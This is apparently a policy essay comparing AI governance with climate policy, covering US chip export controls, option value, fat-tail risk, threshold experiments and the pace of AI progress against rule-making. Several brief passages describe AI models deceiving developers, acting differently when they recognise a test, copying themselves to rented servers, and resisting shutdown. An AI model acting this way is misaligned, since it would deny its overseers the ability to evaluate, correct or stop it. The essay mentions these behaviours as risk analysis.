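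Fossil fuels are physical and countable too, but they lie under dozens of countries, and burning them requires no rare machine. If one exporter stops selling coal, its customers can buy from others, often at a higher price that benefits the remaining exporters. According to the Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world’s CO2 emissions*, 17 of the 20 largest emitters are state-owned companies, so restricting production would reduce many governments' own income. A cheap substitute for coal would solve much of the climate problem, whereas a cheap substitute for advanced chips would remove the means of controlling AI.

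### American export rules and the ways around them

The United States has used these chokepoints against China since 2022, with several changes of direction.

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on exports of powerful AI chips | Tighter, but Nvidia designs versions that comply |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to those versions | Tighter, but Nvidia designs a weaker one |
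| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing a worldwide licensing scheme | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, previously subject to presumed refusal | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies abroad still need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia's first replacement chips for China, the A800 and H800, calculated about as fast as the originals and were slower only at exchanging data with other chips. The looser rules that began in May 2025 also left a gap, through which chips could reach Chinese companies outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to those companies in the year before the government closed the gap.

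The latest rule, in force since 19 November, covers remote access. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still use them over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards that amount, and that those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless they are selling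 to a qualifying American company, in which case they must report the sale.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100s would reach it. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, compared with about five weeks for the Horinger site. So the rule covers far smaller quantities than a frontier training run requires, as long as exporters know who the customers are.

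An estimate made before the rule suggests how much it could affect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total access at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's supply, from these sources:

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
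| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

More than half of the total was therefore rented or smuggled. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that the rented part alone would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

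Despite these gaps in enforcement, China has much less compute than the United States. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. But comparing single sites overstates the national difference. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a fifth as much compute as the five big American owners have, including some rented from American companies.

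### Open-weight models and cheaper training

America's large lead in compute has given it only a modest lead in models. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more chips. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at three to six months, stretching to nine as Washington and the American labs cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. Those outputs had helped Chinese companies keep up, so the compute lead may produce a larger lead in models if American companies can protect their models' outputs.

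Many of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model or change it, including by removing its safeguards. Chip controls can delay the training of such a model, but no government can recall it after release. If open-weight models are nine months behind the leading models, a dangerous ability may be available to everyone nine months after it appears in a closed model. That may be enough time to repair vulnerable software, but hardly enough to build new defences against biological weapons. Chip controls would still limit how many copies of a model a user could run, which matters more for large automated operations than for one person seeking instructions.

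A second limit is that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Belfield acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements, or ways of spreading a training run over many sites, would weaken the case for governing AI through compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than a hundredth of that after seven years, and the 760 chips that would need ten years to train it today could do so in a month. Access to compute would still determine who could build the most capable models of that time, but a modest data centre would be enough to train a model with today's capabilities.

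### Revenue now, less control later

Selling the chips brings in money immediately, but the harm would come later. Under the January 2026 rule, approved H200 sales to China carry a 25% tariff and a volume cap of 50%, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Three million chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each would bring in $75 billion, nearly $19 billion of it for the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exports on that scale in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the shipment would also provide more computing power than ChinaTalk thinks China has available now.

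Selling a lead in compute looks like the short-termist trap in climate policy, but it is harder to undo because the government cannot get the chips back. A government that puts off a carbon tax can still introduce one later, at a higher price. Even if a government keeps its lead in compute, that lead may be worthless if it waits too long.

Selling chips to China isn't always short-sighted. A patient government might do it to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, or because China has chokepoints of its own. According to SemiAnalysis, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said an earlier resumption of Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of materials that American supply chains depend on. That was a trade between rivals, and the US would still need the materials if it planned further ahead.

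The United States could also keep its advantage but fail to use it to make AI safer. The November rule covers customers based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, regardless of what safety tests they run. Its licensing and reporting duties for American exporters concern who gets to use the chips, not how safely American companies train their models. Belfield proposes giving developers, both American and foreign, access to advanced chips only if they accept oversight of frontier training. Without such a condition, the controls slow one competitor but don't stop the others from racing.

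### Do the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency?

Opponents argue that the controls strengthen the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. In their view, few Chinese companies would choose Huawei's slower chips if they could buy Nvidia's freely, so the restrictions give Huawei a protected market, along with the money and experience to improve. Some evidence supports this. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. SemiAnalysis says Chinese companies have adapted to scarcity by using their hardware more efficiently.

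But Huawei has no shortage of customers. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Memory and manufacturing limit its output, and more orders cannot quickly fix either. SemiAnalysis also thinks Beijing knows it must secure its own supply of compute, so Beijing would probably have paid for a domestic industry even without controls, though perhaps a smaller one.

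Epoch AI expects the controls to keep working for some years. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China's memory production is growing fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold, so the combined gap in 2028 would be about 100 to 1. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

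The forecast is much less certain after 2030. Huawei plans to release its first AI chips with stacked layers of circuits that year, and stacking could partly make up for its lack of advanced lithography machines. The controls may therefore be widening the gap this decade but also making it end sooner. China has the most reason to accept inspections in return for chips while it can't make enough of its own, so the United States has perhaps four years to offer that trade.

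## Irreversible harm and unknown thresholds

A country that sells advanced chips to a rival cannot get them back, but it can respond, for instance by building more of its own. Many other decisions about AI and the climate are hard to reverse, and how much that matters depends on what people can do afterwards. Some harm is difficult or expensive to undo, some is permanent although people can limit its effects, and the worst leaves people unable to respond at all.

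| Harm | Can people undo it? | Can they still respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Yes, at high cost | Yes |
| Loss of an ice sheet | Not for thousands of years | Yes, by building sea walls or moving |
| Release of a model's weights | No, because copies remain | Yes, by improving defences against misuse |
| Entrenched dependence on AI | Yes, at a cost that grows each year | Yes, while enough people keep the necessary skills |
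| Full loss of control over AI | No | No |

Harm that is costly to reverse can lead to irreversible harm. Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but removing it late might not save the large polar ice sheets. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) cites research that puts the critical level for these ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The air already contains more than the lower figure.

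Dependence on AI could similarly become harder to reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes people gradually handing over mental work to AI. A hospital that stopped training doctors to read scans could start again, but it would first need someone able to teach them. Loss of control also has milder forms. For example, engineers could probably shut down an AI system that had copied itself to a few rented servers. Loss of control belongs in the bottom row only if the system can prevent people from shutting it down.

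The scale measures more than the number of deaths. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe, and those deaths were irreversible, but the survivors could rebuild.

### The value of keeping a choice open

When a decision is irreversible and people will soon know more about its effects, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. A government that preserves a forest can still build on the land later, but it cannot get the forest back after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for decisions about natural areas, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year.

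Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may release a new model's weights now or must wait a year. Releasing them now would bring $4 billion of benefits in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model proves safe and brings another $20 billion, and a 20% chance that it proves dangerous and does $70 billion of damage. On average, releasing now is worth

4 + (0.8 × 20) − (0.2 × 70) = $6 billion

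Releasing the model looks better than never releasing it, which is worth nothing. If researchers can find out within the year whether the model is dangerous, the government can also wait, giving up the first $4 billion, and then allow only a safe model. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 20 = $16 billion. The table gives the average values in billions of dollars.

| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
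| Nobody can recall the weights, and research reveals nothing | 6 | 2 |
| Nobody can recall the weights, but research reveals any danger | 6 | 16 |
| The company can recall the weights, and research reveals any danger | 20 | 16 |

The research raises the value of waiting from $2 billion to $16 billion. Economists call the extra $14 billion quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is the better choice only in the middle row, where the release is irreversible and the year of waiting brings new knowledge. If the company could recall the weights, it would do better to release them now and withdraw them if the research found a danger.

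Waiting would be better even if the research were imperfect, as long as it identified at least 29% of dangerous models and never misclassified a safe one as dangerous. A government facing an election at the end of the first year might still choose release, because voters would by then have seen the $4 billion but none of the damage.

### When caution is irreversible too

Precaution can also commit a government to something it later regrets. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, and gives the example of fishing fleets, which have few other uses. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes the same difficulty with clean energy: emitting greenhouse gases might turn out to be a hugely expensive, irreversible mistake, but so might investing heavily in technology that proves partly unnecessary.

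Delaying AI wastes less equipment, since a company can build a postponed data centre later, but a country that delays may lose its lead over a rival. In the example above, waiting is worth $10 billion more than releasing now. A one-in-five chance of permanently losing an advantage worth $50 billion would cancel that gain. If a rival was going to release an equally dangerous model anyway, waiting would be worth only $2 billion, because it would not prevent the damage.

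Some people whom advanced AI might have saved would also die during a delay, which is Bostrom's concern. Other precautions could do lasting harm if they went wrong. A world authority strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might also be able to stay in power forever, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. Option value is therefore a better argument for short delays, with a research programme and a date for reconsidering, than for permanent arrangements.

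### Weitzman's argument from fat tails

In a normal distribution (the bell curve), extreme outcomes quickly become so rare that an analyst can ignore them, but in a fat-tailed distribution their probability falls much more slowly. Weitzman argued that climate risk has a fat tail because nobody has enough experience of extreme warming to rule it out.

Weitzman started from 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and added an allowance for gases that warming would release from thawing soils. This gave a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude". A bell curve centred on 3°C, with the same 5% chance of exceeding 10°C, would make warming of more than 20°C about 300 times less likely than he estimated.

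If the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero, and larger falls do not become unlikely quickly enough, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk, however heavily it discounts the future.

Weitzman did not take this result literally. He put a very large but finite value on the end of civilisation, and showed that how much people should give up to avoid it then depends mostly on that value. In one example, if the catastrophe has a 0.5% probability and counts as a loss of 1,000 times current consumption, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it, before any discounting.

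### Nordhaus's criticism

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is one in 10²⁰, but no society would do that.

The theorem also requires more than a fat tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, it holds only if people's coefficient of risk aversion is at least one higher than an exponent that measures how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as disasters get worse. Nordhaus estimated this exponent at about 2.3 to 4.5, using economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and a second set of disasters in richer countries. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would require a coefficient of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

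Nordhaus also thought Weitzman's temperatures were too high. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, but combining independent studies properly should narrow the range, because together they contain more information than any one of them. Nordhaus also took ice cores covering 400,000 years as evidence that analysts could ignore warming above about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

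Nordhaus's last objection, the most useful for policy, is that the theorem describes how bad a risk is but does not include any policies. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they should not affect what governments do, however terrible an impact would be. He concluded that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal, but that nobody had yet found a case in which they outweigh every other consideration.

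### Does the argument apply to AI?

Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman put "runaway computer systems" on a list of other possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement". Weitzman felt climate change was more critical than anything else on the list, though he admitted this was perhaps only intuition. AI has since moved up such lists. In May 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) published a lecture on the economics of extinction risk whose first case study was advanced AI.

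Weitzman's test was how far theory and experience can rule out the worst outcomes. They can largely do so for asteroids, because astronomers know enough to say that a huge one is extremely unlikely to hit the Earth soon. By this test, Weitzman's argument now seems to fit AI better than climate change. Nordhaus could look for a limit to warming in ice cores, but there is no record of earlier superintelligent systems, and no known physical limit would stop the damage from AI short of extinction.

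If people put a finite value on their lives, extinction is a finite loss, so the expected loss from AI is not infinite either. Anyone who accepts estimates like Hinton's or Ord's also doesn't need an infinite loss to justify spending more on prevention. A 10% chance is not an extreme tail, and the ordinary cost-benefit calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley already support the extra spending.

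The argument matters more to people who think the risk is tiny. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the risk of extinction grows but stays below an almost negligible ceiling. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid that risk, especially if the planner was patient and expected AI to bring fast growth. Weitzman's reasoning therefore gives sceptics a good reason not to treat a small and uncertain probability as zero, although it doesn't establish how much they should spend.

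### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Weitzman and Nordhaus consider what society as a whole should do. When countries decide separately, uncertainty can also stop them from cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

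| What the students knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold contributed about half as much as those who did, even though they proposed higher targets. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but 82% bought fewer than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain.

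A student's own incentives explain most of this. Suppose the group is on course to buy 200 chips, which would make it safe. A student who leaves out one €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have paid back €0.05. The missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which costs the student only €0.15 on average. If the threshold lay between 145 and 155 and the group were on course to buy 155, a missing chip would raise the chance by 10 percentage points and cost the student €1.50 on average, so it would pay to buy it. The incentive to leave out a chip disappears when the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

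*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which groups tried to avoid a loss by reaching a threshold they knew only as a range. When the range was 145 to 155, four groups in ten were completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When it was 140 to 160, every group failed. Barrett and Dannenberg think the same incentives explain why governments agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it.

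### Which case does AI resemble?

Governments facing AI risk are closer to the groups that failed. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape human control, or whether there is a sharp threshold. The students at least knew that every number in the range was equally likely. Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that uncertainty did the most damage when players, like governments dealing with AI, did not know the odds either.

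Having only a few leading developers would not solve this problem, because the 16-chip limit depends on the size of the loss rather than the number of players. If each student had stood to lose €95 or more instead of €15, buying enough chips to be safe would have made sense even with a range of 100 to 200, if the others did the same. Extinction would be a far greater loss than most climate damage, so even a vague threshold might deter governments from racing. But a government that saw only one chance in ten that the threshold exists would be deterred a tenth as much.

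The students could also make up for one another's missing chips, whereas restraint in AI is closer to a weakest-link good.

### Could capability tests reveal the threshold?

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Governments could agree on a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, as some companies have done for their own models. AI policy has an advantage over climate policy here, because developers can test a model before releasing it, whereas nobody can test the effects of warming on the planet before it happens. The advantage is smaller for loss of control, since testing requires running the system, which can itself do harm, as the incident at AISI illustrates.

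A warning may have to be very precise to change behaviour. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six in Australia played a ten-round game. Some groups knew they had to raise $120 to avoid losing most of their money. The rest knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and some of them got a narrower range halfway through.

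| Information about the target | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 61% |

The improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance, because each version had only ten groups. Of the ten groups that received the more precise warning, only two paid the $132, or $22 per member, that would have made them completely safe.

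A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 people in groups of five. Halfway through, some groups learned that the target was about 150 tokens instead of about 100. They then contributed much more, but only 36% of the groups given the most precise warning reached 150. Of the groups that knew the exact figure from the start, 64% reached it, so a known threshold does not guarantee success when reaching it requires large contributions.

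AI evaluations are much less precise than these warnings. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and researchers may discover an ability only after a model has been in use for months. Lawmakers can set a more exact threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, but Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a threshold is credible only if it comes from science rather than politics. Nobody thinks that slightly exceeding 10²⁶ operations turns a safe model into a catastrophic one.

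An arbitrary line can still work if crossing it is sure to bring a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for climate change and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Capability tests could set such a line for AI even if they cannot show where catastrophe would begin.

### Learning from damage

Climate damage mostly builds up over decades, which gives governments a chance to learn from it. Weitzman thought this left more room to correct mistakes than some faster catastrophes would, but he also recognized that the climate takes centuries to respond fully to emissions. By the time people have learned from one degree of warming, they may have made the next one hard to avoid.

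AI also causes gradual and limited harm, and developers can learn from fraud, hacking and failed tests, but these lessons may not prepare them for the worst case. They can study a model that tried to deceive them and failed, but a correction that works on that model might not work on one clever enough to succeed. If the first successful deception led to a full loss of control, developers would have no chance to try another correction.

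Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through twenty years unharmed would be 82%, and if it were 0.1%, the chance would be 98%. After twenty safe years, somebody who had initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would put the probability of the lower one at only about 55%. A government that keeps postponing climate policy will at least see the damage increase, but one that postpones action on AI for twenty years could see nothing to suggest that this was a mistake.

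## How fast the problem changes compared with the rules

A government that waits for better evidence about a technology may find the technology hard to change by the time the evidence arrives. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. Once its effects are clear, firms, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

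Climate policy is at the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, since scientists know a great deal about what fossil fuels do and the world's power stations and steelworks already run on them. Frontier AI is at an earlier stage. Governments can still steer it more easily than they can replace an energy system, but they know less about which direction to choose. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised choosing policies whose mistakes people could discover and correct easily. With AI, the period when mistakes are easy to correct may be short.

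### Climate talks and AI releases

| Climate diplomacy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| 1992: a framework convention sets a general goal | November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1997: the Kyoto Protocol sets targets for rich countries | March 2023: GPT-4 |
| 2005: Kyoto enters into force | September 2024: o1, trained to reason at length before it answers |
| 2015: the Paris Agreement | December 2025: GPT-5.2 |
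| Since 2020: new national pledges every five years | October and November 2026: four Gemini 4 models from Google |

The left column covers more than thirty years and the right column covers four years. Google released its four models within about five weeks, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). If talks on an AI treaty had begun the month ChatGPT came out and moved at the same speed, the treaty would take effect in late 2033. The Paris Agreement entered into force within a year of its adoption, but it contained few legal obligations. Negotiators expected opposition in the US Senate, so they wrote an agreement the president could join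 without a Senate vote.

Smaller groups can reach agreement faster. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks: 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26% in eight months in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. Since a few countries and companies matter most in frontier AI, an agreement among them might take closer to the time needed in 1947. But talks about new technologies also tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. Cihon and colleagues think both conditions apply to AI, and add that the leading developers can use the delay to establish practices of their own.

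### Measuring the pace of AI

Release dates show how often companies ship products, but not how much better the products are. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research, an ability that could affect the speed of all later progress. The models worked on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI agent, the same one every time, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

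Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the standard. A model that needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 hours would be twice as efficient. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with a range of 1.7 to 5 months.

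The same attempts show much slower progress if one ignores computing time and measures only the quality of the final result. That score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration, although models now reach a good result much sooner.

The next table illustrates how much each measure would grow between reviews of a rule if its trend continued. It is not a forecast.

| Time between reviews | Efficiency at choosing experiments | Quality of the final result |
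|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 256 times | 3.1 times |
| 5 years | About 1 million times | 17 times |

At the faster rate, five years would bring 20 doublings, or a million-fold gain. A seventh of a second of computing would then achieve what now takes 40 hours, so the trend will almost certainly not last that long. It is also based on models spanning less than a year. But even the slower rate is fast compared with climate change. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air grows by about 3% in five years, so the problem will be much the same from one five-yearly review to the next.

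The test may exaggerate progress in AI research as a whole, because its problems were small and came with a quick, clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with only four problems this could be chance. The test also does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving. None of the 540 solutions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, but the human experts did not produce one either.

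When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into an existing forecasting model as an exercise, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and list several reasons to distrust it. A five-year review that began today would finish after both dates.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, past rates of progress could be a poor guide to how often rules need revising. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. It said AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the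 laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) traces the remarks to the Financial Times and reports that he also credited it for the quicker pace of releases.

The October report's figures, as given in The News International, could support either account. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% to 91%, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

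Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose coding takes 20% of the time needed to develop a model and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The whole job then takes 82% as long as before, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for the results. AI could also contribute a lot to progress without accelerating it, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the laboratory needs more help just to keep its old pace.

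People still seem to make the decisions that would remove this limit. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, cites an assessment of four frontier laboratories by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR saw no sign that any of these laboratories left its research priorities or its spending to AI agents.

Google has reasons to tell regulators that little has changed and investors that a lot has, so neither statement is enough to show how fast its AI is changing. A regulator would learn more from the company's records of how long projects take and how much computing power they use. Without those records, it could not tell whether an annual review was frequent enough.

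### Rules that last and rules that can change

Climate laws mainly need to last. A company deciding whether to build a wind farm needs to believe that a carbon price will still exist in twenty years, and a tonne of carbon dioxide will have much the same effect then as it does now. AI rules also need protection from lobbying and changes of government, but they can fail because the technology changes, even if nobody weakens them. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 did not cover general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating the text, and they added duties for these models. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's other duties.

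The speed of change in AI makes the short-termist trap different in kind from the one in climate policy. Making a law impossible to repeal is mostly a success for climate policy, but an AI law that nobody can revise might protect people only from the models of the year it passed. Yet any procedure that lets officials update a rule quickly also lets them weaken it quickly, and a government facing an election can describe weakening a rule as updating it.

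Environmental law has also been slow to adapt to changing problems. Cihon and colleagues describe how the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment, almost thirty years after the original treaty.

One answer is for the law to require developers to test dangerous models and act on the results, while an agency chooses the tests and revises them as models improve. The EU's AI Act works partly like this, since the Commission can change, without a new law, the amount of training compute that brings a model under stricter rules. The Montreal Protocol is similar in that its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a vote that binds everyone, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each country has to ratify.

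Delegation moves the political fight to the agency, where fewer people are watching. Cihon and colleagues warn that a single central body gives lobbyists one target, citing corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. A government that lacks the votes to repeal an AI law could also appoint officials who will not enforce it.

Legislators can instead set a date for reviewing the whole law. Cihon and colleagues list periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless renewed, among the ways to keep institutions adaptable. Much depends on what happens if the legislature does nothing. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If an AI law needed renewal every year and each vote had an 80% chance of passing, the law would have only a 33% chance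 of surviving five votes. Legislators can avoid this by keeping the old rule in force until a new one replaces it, although the old rule may by then be doing little.

A third design ties a duty to what models can do instead of to a date. For example, a law could require outside inspection of any laboratory whose models choose experiments twice as efficiently as human experts. The faster models improved, the sooner the duty would apply. Such a law might also be easier to pass, because politicians who give little weight to future costs should object less to a duty that nobody has to meet yet. The objections would come when a model was about to reach the threshold and the laboratory had money at stake.

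Measuring whether a model had crossed the line would also be hard. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5's efficiency runs from barely above the experts' level to more than four times that level. At the recent rate of doubling, that range equals about six months of progress, so two honest laboratories could disagree by half a year about when the duty began. Regulators could set the line low to allow for the error, then lift the duty if later tests showed it was premature.

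### How often scientists report to governments

Updating rules requires somebody to establish what has changed. In 2023, GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* argued that nobody could fully specify rules for AI at the outset because its uses and risks were too unpredictable. It proposed an intergovernmental panel to establish the facts and advise governments, with a name modelled on that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two bodies now do parts of that job.

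| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Mandate | Climate science, effects and responses | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI |
| Frequency | Full assessment every five to eight years | Full report about once a year, with shorter updates | Annual report |
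| Role of governments | Approve the main summaries line by line | Nominate advisers, but the writers decide the text | Appoint the 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity |

Government approval of IPCC summaries is slow, but once delegates from nearly every country have accepted each sentence, their governments find it harder to dispute the science in later negotiations. The delay does fairly little harm to climate policy. The first volume of the last assessment covered papers accepted by January 2021, and the final synthesis came out in March 2023. An AI report on the same timetable would have come out the month GPT-4 was released and drawn partly on evidence from almost two years before ChatGPT.

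Because the AI bodies gave up line-by-line approval by governments, they can report more often, but governments can also ignore their findings more easily, especially findings that would justify an expensive rule. To combine the two methods, governments could approve a short statement of basic facts every few years, and experts could issue updates on their own authority in between. An annual report may still be too slow for some purposes, since the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured would double four times between editions. If a rule took effect when models reached a certain capability, regulators would need test results for each model as it came out.

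### How quickly new abilities affect society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody redesigns them. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argued that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

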